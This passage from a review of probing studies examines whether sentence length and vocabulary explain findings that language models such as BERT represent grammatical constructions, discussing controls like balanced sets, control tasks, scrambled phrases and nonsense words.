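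Sentence length varies with the argument structure construction because constructions differ in how many phrases accompany the verb. A transitive sentence has one object. A ditransitive adds a recipient, often a single name, while a caused-motion sentence usually adds a preposition, an article and a noun.

### Counting the words on sixteen cards

Sentence length can closely follow the construction, as it does on Bencini and Goldberg's cards. All four cards of a construction have the same number of words, whichever verb they contain. Someone who saw only the word count and answered "transitive" for four words, "ditransitive" for five and "caused-motion" for seven would label every card of those three constructions correctly.

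| Construction | Words on each card | Answer from word count | Cards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 4 | transitive | 4 of 4 |
| Ditransitive | 5 | ditransitive | 4 of 4 |
| Resultative | 5 | ditransitive | 0 of 4 |
| Caused-motion | 7 | caused-motion | 4 of 4 |

This rule gets 12 of the 16 cards right, while guessing would get four right on average. Word count doesn't help predict the verb, because every length occurs equally often with *throw*, *get*, *slice* and *take*. Sorting by length gives piles of four, eight and four cards. Turning these piles into a pure construction sort takes four moves, while a pure verb sort takes twelve, the maximum. Sorting by length therefore favours the outcome that researchers have taken as evidence for constructions.

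The people who sorted the cards saw the same sentence lengths, so length could have influenced them too. Two later experiments make it unlikely that length alone decided how people sorted. The beginners among the Chinese speakers of English saw the same lengths but sorted mainly by verb, as did 40 German speakers in a study by Kirsch that Li and colleagues cite. The German cards have the same pattern of four, five, seven and five words, except for one caused-motion card with six. Yet the language models that Li and colleagues tested on these German cards grouped them more by construction, so the models may have been grouping by length where people did not.

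The English sentences that Li and colleagues generated share this pattern. In the set of sixteen they print, "Harry sliced the bread" has four words, "Henry sliced Eric the box" and "John sliced the book apart" have five, and "Sam sliced the ball onto the bed" has seven. The other three verbs give the same counts. A program generated all 1,000 sets from fixed templates, so the rest probably follow the same pattern. Li and colleagues discuss possible confounds but do not mention length.

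Differences in sentence length don't force a model to group sentences by construction, since the model trained on only 1 million tokens saw the same differences and grouped the sentences more by verb. But the larger models might have been grouping sentences partly by length rather than by construction, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The existing sentences would allow a partial check. The ditransitive and resultative sentences all have five words, so a model that separates them must be using something other than length. If a sorter separated the other two constructions perfectly and divided these eight sentences at random, the result would be about three moves from a pure construction sort. So only scores clearly below three would show that a model used more than length. Li and colleagues do not report how well the models separated this pair.

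Sentence length is less likely to explain the results of their experiment with nonsense sentences. The templates range from four words ("He cut it seasonal") to six ("He registered it on the diamond"), but the verb is always the second word, and length doesn't obviously explain why *traded* ends up closest to *gave*.

### A probe with length held constant

Weissweiler and colleagues' probe for the comparative correlative is the most careful attempt to remove length. They wrote a small grammar that generates both true instances and distractors from the same kinds of words:

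| Label | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative correlative | The + comparative + *the* + number + noun + verb | The harder the two cats fight |
| Distractor | The + comparative + number + verb + *the* + noun | The harder two fight the cats |

In the first pattern, *harder* is an adverb and *two* modifies *cats*. In the second, *harder* is an adjective and *two* stands for two people or things that fight the cats. A full sentence has two such halves, and in both classes the grammar can insert the same sorts of phrases before, between and after them, such as "It was recently announced that" or "under the roof". Every word is equally likely to appear in either class, so only word order indicates the label, not vocabulary or word count. The researchers also used different verbs, nouns, comparatives and numbers for training and testing.

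They then selected sentences so that the two labels were equally frequent at every length. For a feature f with values v, the selected set is

D_f = the union, over every value v and both labels l, of S(D, v, l, n),

where S draws n sentences that have the value v and the label l from the full collection D. If f is length, a sentence of 20 words is as likely to be a distractor as a true instance, and so is a sentence of 30 words. The researchers made separate sets of this kind for the position where the construction starts, the position of its second half and the distance between the halves.

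They also tested whether the probe could generalise. They trained it only on the lowest quarter of a feature's range and tested it on the whole range. If sentences ran from 10 to 50 words, for instance, the training sentences would have between 10 and 20. A probe that had memorised what short comparative correlatives look like would fail on the long ones.

Generated sentences are unnatural, so Weissweiler and colleagues repeated the experiment with text from the web. They searched for sentences that contain *the* plus a comparative twice and grouped them by their sequence of word classes. They labelled the sequences by hand, which gave 9,710 true instances, such as "The higher up the nicer!", and 533 distractors, such as "Subtract the smaller from the larger". No sequence appeared in both training and testing. The probe was a logistic regression on mean-pooled vectors from the large versions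 of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

| Model | Generated sentences | Web sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | Nearly perfect, with no visible effect of length or position | Best of the three, at least 80% from the middle layers on |
| RoBERTa-large | Separates the classes from the third layer on, with some effect of length | Second, at least 80% from the middle layers on |
| BERT-large | Separates the classes from the third layer on, with some effect of length and a dip around layer 10 | Lowest, but at least 80% from the middle layers on |

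In the earlier layers of BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy on the generated sentences fell as the sentences grew longer, as expected of a probe trained on short ones. In the last few layers, accuracy rose with length. Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that these layers encode more about meaning, which might interfere most in short sentences, but they did not test this.

Web sentences with different labels contain different words, and the probe beat chance on them even in the first layers, where it can only have been using vocabulary. The scores for individual lengths are also rough, because there were only ten training and five test web sentences for each value of a feature.

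Even with length controlled, the probe may have detected that the generated distractors are ungrammatical, not that they lack the construction, because they put two complete clauses side by side without a conjunction, which English rarely allows. This can't explain the web results, because distractors such as "Subtract the smaller from the larger" are normal English. *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, the journal version, also cautions that logistic regression probes are not robust to confounds.

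Length is still unlikely to explain either set of results. Length and label were uncorrelated in the probe's training data, and the probe also worked on sentences longer than any it had trained on. This supports the conclusion that these three models represent the form of the comparative correlative, though they made little use of its meaning in the semantic tests.

### When length hides structure

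Length can also lower a probe's score. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied probes that recover a sentence's dependency tree, the diagram in which linguists link each word to the word it depends on. In "The mouse moves", *mouse* depends on *moves*. A structural probe learns a matrix B such that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

comes close to the number of links between words i and j in the tree. A program then connects the words using the shortest of these distances, and accuracy is the share of true links that it recovers. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained such probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using annotated web text.

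The probes linked two words more readily when they were closer together in a sentence. In simple sentences with added adverbs, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb reduced accuracy by 0.4. Accuracy also fell for links deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probe did about as well as raw distances between vectors, which involve no training. How predictable the words were made little difference.

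The distance between subject and verb affected the probe more than the depth of embedding when the researchers set the two against each other. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are next to each other, while the outermost pair, *mouse* and *moves*, is far apart. The probe did better on the inner pairs. It did poorly even when a single phrase separated the subject from its verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it often linked *moves* to *cat*, and it was wrong more often than right.

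Diego-Simón and colleagues give several possible reasons. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short distances. A linear probe may also distort structure that the model encodes nonlinearly, or the models may represent long links poorly. Still, the probes recovered far more of the tree than a baseline that used only the distance between words.

These probes look for links between words rather than constructions, but constructional probes could have the same problem. In "Meg sliced the ham onto the plate", *onto* comes three words after the verb it belongs to. If a probe handles such links badly, it will underestimate what the model represents about longer constructions. This problem may also explain why accuracy on the comparative correlative fell as sentences got longer in the earlier layers of BERT and RoBERTa. A low score on long sentences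 is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a construction.

### Length and grammaticality

Another way to handle length is to measure how much of a probe's success it predicts. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* does this for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences, μ₁, and that of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and uses the difference as a direction:

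θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The probe labels a sentence grammatical if θ·x > 0, where x is the sentence's centred vector. The researchers represented each sentence by the vector of its final punctuation mark instead of the mean over all its words, which avoids the effects of averaging.

They trained a probe on each of 40 datasets of minimal pairs and tested it on all 40, which gives 1,600 combinations per model. A test counted as successful if the probe did significantly better, and at least five percentage points better, than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The success rate ranged from 8% for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding tests where the training and test data concerned the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the rates by only about two percentage points on average.

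A probe might transfer between datasets merely because their sentences look alike. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from three kinds of similarity, with a separate baseline u for each model:

accuracy = a + b₁·(difference in length) + b₂·(shared words) + b₃·(similarity of vectors) + u + error.

They measured the difference in length by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share p(n) of sentences with n words in one dataset with the share q(n) in the other:

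KL = Σ p(n) log(p(n) / q(n)).

The measure of length difference is zero when both datasets have the same mix of sentence lengths. All three kinds of similarity had a significant effect on accuracy. After their contribution was removed, accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled-label probes, so similar lengths helped the probes transfer but do not fully explain their success.

A control within the sentences supports this. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are identical before the verb. Probes on the word before the verb found no signal in any model, but probes on the verb did.

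Sentence length could still affect the results through probability. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences are usually less probable. To test whether the probes were detecting improbable sentences, the researchers reversed the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability. They trained probes on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have done no better than chance on normal sentences, but the largest drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 percentage points.

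This is strong evidence for a general representation of grammaticality, but it does not show whether the models distinguish one grammatical construction from another. The regression also compares whole datasets, so it would not control for length if sentences with the two labels differed in length within a dataset, as the four constructions on the sorting cards do.

### How to control for length

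*What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), a benchmark of probing tasks that predates probing for constructions, lists sentence length among the properties that researchers should control. One of its tasks is to predict the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree, and the benchmark selects sentences so that depth does not correlate with length.

The easiest control is a baseline classifier given only the length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests whether a model's vectors predict, before it writes a program, whether the program will work. It reports the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. A baseline given only the prompt length scored 0.657, and the probe on the model's vectors scored 0.881. Three nonlinear classifiers did no better with the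 length, so the baseline's linearity doesn't explain its lower score.

Ramezani and colleagues did not include a sentence-length baseline in their BERT study, but a classifier that only counted words would score about 75% on their templates. Their probes scored 65 points above chance, but only about 15 points above that baseline. Vocabulary might explain the rest, since the five-word transitive template has two determiners and the five-word ditransitive template has only one.

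A stronger control is to subtract the influence of length from the vectors. For each dimension i, researchers fit a line

hᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ·n + rᵢ,

where n is the sentence length, and train the probe on the remainder rᵢ. In the code study, this lowered the AUC from 0.881 to 0.842. A related method finds the direction d along which length varies and deletes it from each vector (h − (h·d)d, if d has length 1). *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies this to OLMo 3.1 32B, in a probe for unsound claims about research methods, which were systematically shorter than sound ones. Length alone reached an AUC of 0.81, and the probe still reached 0.79 after the deletion. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the length baseline was tested within subject areas and the probe on new ones.

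Both methods remove only the linear effect of sentence length. Averaging over a sentence's n tokens makes the variance of the vectors shrink as 1/n, so some information about length may remain for a probe to detect.

Matching avoids this assumption by choosing sentences of similar length for each label. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which probes for the difference between reasoning and memorisation tasks, shows how close the match has to be. In the original data, length alone predicted the label with an accuracy of about 0.965. After the researchers matched the examples within ranges of length, the accuracy was still 0.65, because examples in the same range can differ in length. Weissweiler and colleagues removed this remaining difference by balancing the labels at each exact length.

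In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used three of these controls on one problem and showed how much the choice of control matters. They trained linear probes on sentence vectors from three models to predict how many separate statements human annotators had found in a sentence. Longer sentences contain more statements, so token count was a strong baseline.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with human count | Same, with length removed | Correct order in pairs of equal length |
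|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.81 | −0.04 | not defined |
| Probe, MiniLM (2021) | 0.83 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Probe, Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B (2025) | 0.77 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Probe, Qwen3-Embedding 4B (2025) | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71% |

Two of the three probes do worse than counting tokens in the first column, but the other columns show that all three carry information that length does not. The comparison of equal-length pairs is the easiest to interpret, because length cannot help and chance is 50%, but it requires enough such pairs. Li, Wu and Cui had 2,341, while the sorting cards have equal lengths only for ditransitives and resultatives.

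### Where length is part of the form

All of these controls assume that length is separate from the property under test. That is reasonable for working code or unsound claims, but less so for argument structure constructions. Suppose a researcher takes the vectors for the sixteen sorting cards and subtracts from each one the average vector of all cards with the same number of words. This removes any effect of length on the averages, whether or not the effect is linear. But the four-word cards are exactly the transitives and the seven-word cards are exactly the caused-motion sentences, so both constructions now have an average of zero. A probe that compares averages can no longer distinguish them, even if the model represents both well. Only the difference between ditransitives and resultatives remains.

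The caused-motion construction requires a phrase that the transitive lacks, so a network that represents this phrase represents part of the construction's form. When a score falls after a correction for sentence length, some of the drop may therefore come from removing real grammatical information. The uncorrected score is likely to overstate what a model represents and the corrected one may understate it, so researchers should publish both.

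Better sentences can reduce the problem, because the number of phrases does not determine the number of words. "Pat threw it there" is a caused-motion sentence with four words, and "Anita threw the heavy old hammer yesterday" is a transitive with seven. Researchers could train a probe on short caused-motion sentences and long transitives, then test it on the usual long caused-motion sentences and short transitives, much as the grammaticality study reversed probability. A probe that relied on length would score below chance. Neither Li and colleagues nor the two BERT studies ran such a test. The sentences would need varied vocabulary, or the probe could learn that *there* signals one construction and adjectives the other.

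## Whether vocabulary explains the results

Some words occur mostly in one construction. *Way* is a fixed part of the *way* construction, *from* often signals removal, and *gave* usually takes two objects. A probe that has learned these associations can label most sentences correctly without detecting any grammatical pattern. Vocabulary explains part of the published scores, and the best evidence that it does not explain all of them comes from phrases with the right words in the wrong order.

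### Typical words as a shortcut

A linear probe on a mean-pooled vector h adds up evidence word by word. If the words of a sentence have the vectors h₁ to hₙ, then

w·h = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n,

so each word contributes a score of its own. Before the first layer, a word's vector does not depend on its neighbours, and the probe amounts to a list of words with points attached. Suppose that training on ditransitive and removal sentences gives *gave* 3 points, *him* and *her* 1, *took* −2, *from* −3 and every other word 0. A positive average means "ditransitive".

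| Sentence | Points | Average | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gave him the book. | 3 + 1 | 0.8 | ditransitive (correct) |
| He took it from her. | −2 − 3 + 1 | −0.8 | removal (correct) |
| He took her a message. | −2 + 1 | −0.2 | removal (wrong) |

A probe that relies on vocabulary fails only where a construction contains untypical words, and a test set from the same source as the training set may have few such sentences. Probing a single word's vector doesn't prevent this reliance, because attention soon mixes information about the neighbouring words into that vector.

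To try to remove this shortcut, Li and colleagues generated sentences that shared no vocabulary within a construction, and Dunn and Eida subtracted the vector of the shuffled sentence. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* found that shared words were associated with better transfer at the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical and at the end of the sentence, but not immediately before the deciding word.

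### "Day to day" and "plastic to plastic"

Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, combined more controls for vocabulary than most studies of constructions do. They tested the base version of BERT (2018) on a minor English pattern, a noun repeated around a preposition, as in "day to day" and "word for word". The nouns almost always lack a determiner, although *day* normally needs one. The phrase can modify a noun ("day to day responses") or a verb ("I was living moment to moment"), and its meaning varies with the preposition. The researchers studied only phrases with *to* and two identical nouns.

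The researchers searched a large corpus of American English and set aside phrases that follow *from*, which linguists sometimes treat as a separate construction. After cleaning the data, they annotated the remaining 6,599 instances for meaning. Two people annotated over a quarter of these and agreed on 84% of that subset. The researchers also collected 456 distractors, such as "Then there's the problem of sticking plastic to plastic". Here *stick* takes an object and a phrase with *to*, and the two nouns happen to match.

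The probe is a logistic regression on the vector for *to*, which avoids the effects of mean pooling. Any information that distinguishes the phrases must reach this vector from the surrounding words.

Very common phrases like "day to day" could have dominated the results, so Scivetti and Schneider kept at most 20 sentences per noun. They also split the data by noun, so a probe can't succeed by remembering individual nouns. If "day to day" appears in training, for example, the test set may contain "week to week" but never "day to day".

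A probe can succeed by recognising kinds of nouns rather than the construction itself. The construction favours time words and body parts, and a model represents *week* much as it represents *day*. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a classifier on vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Given only the noun's vector, this baseline reached about 68%. The probe on BERT passed 90% by layer 5 and did well with as few as ten training examples per class instead of 287.

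The gap between 68% and 90% overstates what BERT adds, because the baseline doesn't use the rest of the sentence. Many distractors come from verbs that take both an object and a phrase with *to*, so the verb is a clue. Scivetti and Schneider acknowledge that words beyond the phrase might help the probe, but they report no baseline that includes them. Zhou and colleagues used a word-count baseline that covered whole sentences for the "so … that" constructions, and a similar one here would make the comparison fairer.

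### Control tasks and selectivity

Scivetti and Schneider also ran a control task, a device that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced for probes that label single words. For a probe that assigns parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it throughout. *Dog* might count as a verb wherever it occurs. No rule of English connects words to these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

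selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model built from LSTMs, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real English, but the large-network probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Using a linear probe, as nearly all studies of constructions do, therefore only partly rules out vocabulary as an explanation for the results.

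Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe predict parts of speech because many words have only one.

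The control score has a ceiling, because a probe cannot have memorised a label for a word it has never encountered. If a share s of the test words also occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability c, the best possible score on average is

s + (1 − s)·c.

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.95. Scivetti and Schneider assigned their random labels by noun, and no noun occurs in both their training and test sets, so s = 0 and the ceiling is 0.5. Their control probe scored around chance, from which they infer that the real probe is highly selective. But the split by noun guarantees that result however good a probe is at memorising, so the control confirms only that the split worked.

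Other researchers have questioned the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task gives each word a single label, whereas a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes it unlike any real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe compared, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite.

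Researchers still use control tasks, and a recent variant suits constructions better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict which will succeed when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the shuffled and real labels, but all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real ones.

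The same idea would work for "day to day". Researchers could sort the nouns into time words, body parts and others, then shuffle the labels "construction" and "distractor" within each group. The difference between the probe's scores on the real and shuffled labels would show how much it detects beyond the kind of noun.

### What 90% means on a lopsided test set

The training data for the first experiment has equal numbers of constructions and distractors, but the test set has 1,409 true instances and only 72 distractors. A probe that always answered "construction" would be right on 95% of the test set. Scivetti and Schneider describe their main score as accuracy on the construction but don't define it. It could be the share of all test sentences that the probe labels correctly, the share of true instances it accepts, or the average of its scores on the two classes. The table applies these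 measures to three invented probes.

| Invented probe | All 1,481 sentences | True instances only | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "construction" | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Right on 94% of true instances and half the distractors | 92% | 94% | 72% |
| Right on 90% of each class | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Under the first two measures, a probe can score above 90% and still get half the distractors wrong, so such a score alone doesn't show that BERT's vectors separate "day to day" from "plastic to plastic".

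Other evidence in the study makes the worst case unlikely. The training data was balanced, so it did not push the probe towards the label "construction". In a later experiment with three classes (two meanings of the construction, plus distractors), Scivetti and Schneider report each class separately, and the probe identified close to 80% of the distractors. That is about 58 out of 72, a sample so small that each sentence changes the result by 1.4 percentage points. This is evidence that the probe can tell the construction from distractors, but less well than the figure of 90% suggests.

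They also report that the three-class probe overpredicts distractors, which lowers its precision on that class. Much of the low precision arises because the test set has far more true instances than distractors. Suppose a probe finds 58 of the 72 distractors and mislabels 10% of the roughly 1,410 true instances as distractors. It would raise 141 false alarms, and its precision would be 58 out of 199, or 29%. On a test set with only 72 true instances, the same probe would raise about seven false alarms and reach a precision of 89%.

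### Scrambled phrases

Scivetti and Schneider's most convincing control changes the word order. If a probe relies on vocabulary, it should accept "I need you to get this for word word" as readily as the normal "word for word". They made four altered versions of each true instance in the test set and ran the probe from the first experiment on them without retraining. They had trained that probe only on phrases with a noun on each side of *to*.

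| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Go room to room … |
| Preposition first | Go to room room … |
| Preposition first, one noun | Go to room … |
| Preposition last | Go room room to … |
| Preposition last, one noun | Go room to … |

In layers 1 to 3 the probe often accepted the altered phrases. It rejected those with the preposition last from about layer 4, but those with the preposition first only from layers 7 to 8. Layer 9 was the best for all four. At layer 5, where the score against distractors had passed 90%, the probe still did not reliably reject "Go to room room". Vocabulary probably explains much of its success in the early layers, and the evidence that BERT represents the form is strongest in the later ones.

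The number of training examples also mattered more for phrases with the preposition last. Ten per class were enough for the probe to tell constructions from distractors, but on these phrases a probe trained on ten did much worse than one trained on more, even in late layers.

Scivetti and Schneider offer two possible reasons why the orders differ. Prepositions may attend mainly to the next word, which is usually their object, so a missing object would show up early. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting ungrammaticality, since "Go to room" sounds closer to normal English than "Go room room to".

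The probe also has only two possible answers, so it can reject a phrase only by classifying it as a distractor. In most distractors, *to* introduces an ordinary object, as in "Go to room", and the probe may be detecting this use of *to* rather than the absence of the construction. However, two of the altered versions contain exactly the same words as the original, so a probe that accepts the original and rejects them must be responding to something other than word choice.

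### Telling two meanings apart

The second half of the study is about meaning. "Moment to moment" expresses succession, one moment after another, while "chest to chest" expresses juxtaposition, two things facing or touching. Succession typically involves nouns of time and space, and juxtaposition typically involves people and body parts, but some nouns occur with both meanings.

The probe chose between succession, juxtaposition and distractor, with roughly 290 training sentences for each. It correctly identified nearly 80% of each class, compared with 33% for random guessing and an average of 54% for the GloVe baseline. Results were weaker with ten training examples per class but stabilized at 25. Succession makes up about 68% of the annotated data, and Scivetti and Schneider find it striking that the probe did about equally well on both meanings. This may be because they balanced the training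 data, and the sentences left for training and testing contain similar numbers of each meaning, with 1,020 cases of succession and 965 of juxtaposition.

Performance was already strong in the early layers, whereas probes for other aspects of meaning often do best in the middle or late ones. In the first experiment, the early layers were also the most easily misled by scrambled word order. Together, these results suggest that the kind of noun explains much of the performance. BERT's advantage over the baseline shows that context also helps, but it is less clear whether that help comes from the meaning of the construction or from other words in the sentence, such as *huddling* before "chest to chest". The researchers did not test scrambled orders on this task.

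### The same test with balanced sets, and in Italian

Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) partly resolve the doubt about scoring in *'Layer su Layer'*. They later reran the English experiments with equal numbers of each class in the test sets as well as the training sets, so that always answering "construction" would score 50%. They report that the probes still did well, though they give the English scores only in a graph. GloVe and FastText, two sets of context-free vectors, produced quite different baselines on the English data, so the 68% partly reflects the choice of GloVe.

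Their main experiment probed an Italian BERT, an Italian RoBERTa-type model and two multilingual models on Italian phrases with *a* ("at/to") and *su* ("on"), such as *strato su strato* ("layer upon layer"). Any noun that appeared in both training and testing had a different label in each. A probe that had memorised each noun's label would get those test sentences wrong, so this is a harder test than using different nouns for training and testing.

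The probes distinguished constructions from distractors well, but they beat the context-free baseline only in the middle to late layers. The scores hardly changed when Gorzoni and colleagues replaced the preposition with BERT's marker for unknown words, so the probes evidently did not need the preposition itself.

The choice of distractors also affected the results. Scivetti and Schneider's distractors differ from the construction in syntactic structure, so a probe could separate the two by ordinary syntax. Gorzoni and colleagues added distractors from related constructions, such as *da agenzia ad agenzia* ("from agency to agency"). When they trained the probe only on accidental look-alikes, overall scores fell slightly, and the probe more often mistook the related constructions for the target. That probe had partly learned to distinguish constructions from accidental look-alikes, which is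 easier than recognising this particular construction.

One cue to meaning was the form of the noun. With *su*, a singular noun expresses succession and a plural noun expresses accumulation. A baseline given the noun with its ending did much better than one given the dictionary form, and the BERT-type models outperformed the inflected-noun baseline only in their highest layers.

Gorzoni and colleagues then tested the probe on two prepositions missing from its training data, *per* ("by") and *dopo* ("after"). Accuracy approached 90% in the last layers, while the context-free baselines dropped. They interpret this as evidence that the prepositions share an abstract meaning. But all 100 test phrases express succession, so a probe that tended to choose succession for unfamiliar phrases would score just as well. A test set with several meanings would show whether the probe was doing this.

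### Nonsense words

Invented words remove familiar vocabulary from the test. The idea goes back to Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied it to probes that recover dependency trees in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). They trained two such probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then replaced words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the same part of speech and endings. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on the altered sentences.

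Both probes did worse with every model. One probe's share of correct links between words fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free vectors with word positions. The other probe predicts the distance between words in the tree. With this probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%, while GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

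Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning, but not that the models lack syntax. The probes were not trained on nonsense sentences, so the drop may be a weakness of the probes. The researchers wanted to include invented words in the training data but did not have enough of them. Later evidence suggests that models treat real and nonsense sentences alike to some extent. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many of the neurons that matter for judging the grammaticality of English sentences also matter for nonsense versions of them.

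Tests of constructional meaning are ambiguous in the same way. Oba and Sugawara found that models, unlike people, did worse with invented words. This may mean that models depend on familiar vocabulary, or only that they handle unfamiliar strings badly. Bonial and colleagues reduce this problem by introducing each invented noun in sentences that give models a meaning to work with but no memorised associations.

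### Shared words in experiments on people

Psychologists had faced this problem earlier. In structural priming, people tend to reuse the sentence structure they have just heard or read, and researchers use this to find out which structures the mind stores. In 1990 Bock and Loebell found that people described pictures with passives about as often after "The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower" as after a true passive. The landing sentence is active, and its "by" phrase names a place rather than an agent. Many researchers took the result as strong evidence that people store abstract syntactic trees without words or meanings attached.

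But the two kinds of sentence also share *by* and a form of *be*. *How abstract is syntax?* (Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment online with 300 English speakers and added a sentence type with neither word. Participants read a sentence aloud and then described a picture. The table gives the change in the share of passive descriptions, compared with the share after active sentences such as "The 747 radioed the airport control tower".

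| Sentence read aloud | Change in passives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The 747 was radioed by the airport control tower | +7.1 |
| The 747 was landing by the airport control tower | +5.9 |
| The 747 has landed near the airport control tower | −0.8 |

The difference between the first two is not statistically significant. For sentences like the third, the data were about 44 times more likely if there was no priming than if there was, so sharing an abstract tree was not enough to produce the effect. Li and colleagues say the study shows that the construction must be shared, but the landing sentence primed passives without being one. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the effect to the *by*-phrase, whatever its meaning.

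Their review found possible confounds in other priming studies too. Experiments on bilinguals avoid shared words, because people read a Spanish passive and then describe a picture in English. But both sentences make the person or thing affected the topic, and that might be what carries over. *Existential priming in L2 Chinese* notes that priming is rarely purely syntactic, and that repeated words can look like syntactic priming or strengthen it.

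Ziegler and colleagues, who include the construction grammarians Goldberg and Bencini, suggest one possible explanation for the effect, which is that people store a partly filled pattern, *by* plus a noun phrase. They leave open whether the word *by* alone produces it. Construction grammarians expect such patterns, which combine fixed words with open slots, but the patterns complicate vocabulary controls in probing. Speakers who know "day to day" also know that its pattern favours time words and body parts. A probe that relies on this preference is using a real property of the construction, but a list of typical nouns would capture that property equally well.

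## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Controls for length and vocabulary can show that a probe has found grammatical information in a model's vectors. Showing that the model uses this information requires intervening in the sentence or inside the network, and few researchers have tried this for constructions. Existing experiments show that constructions affect what models predict, but general grammatical mechanisms explain the results at least as well as a separate category for each construction does.

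### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If probes found what models rely on, models with higher probe scores should also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They trained three kinds of probe to recover dependency trees, then compared each model's probe scores with its accuracy on BLiMP. For the standard structural probe, differences in score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

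They also looked at individual sentences from four of the hardest BLiMP tests. For agreement, they compared whether the probe had found the link between subject and verb with whether the model had scored the grammatical sentence higher than the ungrammatical one. The two outcomes matched 40% to 60% of the time, about what chance would produce.

Only one phenomenon, agreement between words like *themselves* and the noun they refer to, showed a significant relationship between probe scores and accuracy across models. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because of a control probe, which learned only how close two words are in a set of context-free vectors. Its scores could be highly correlated with accuracy on irregular verb forms, an unrelated task. Better models have better vectors in general, so a probe can predict performance without finding anything the model uses. The study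 might have missed a weak relationship, since 32 models is a small sample and their BLiMP scores differ little. It also probed for dependency trees, which are not constructions. Still, the study doesn't support treating a high probe score as a sign of grammatical ability.

Most published work cannot show whether a model uses what a probe finds, because the work is purely observational. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers from before August 2025. Of these, 147 used a probe, sometimes alongside other methods, and 85% of the 147 reported recovering the information they tested for. Only 19% of the research used interventions.

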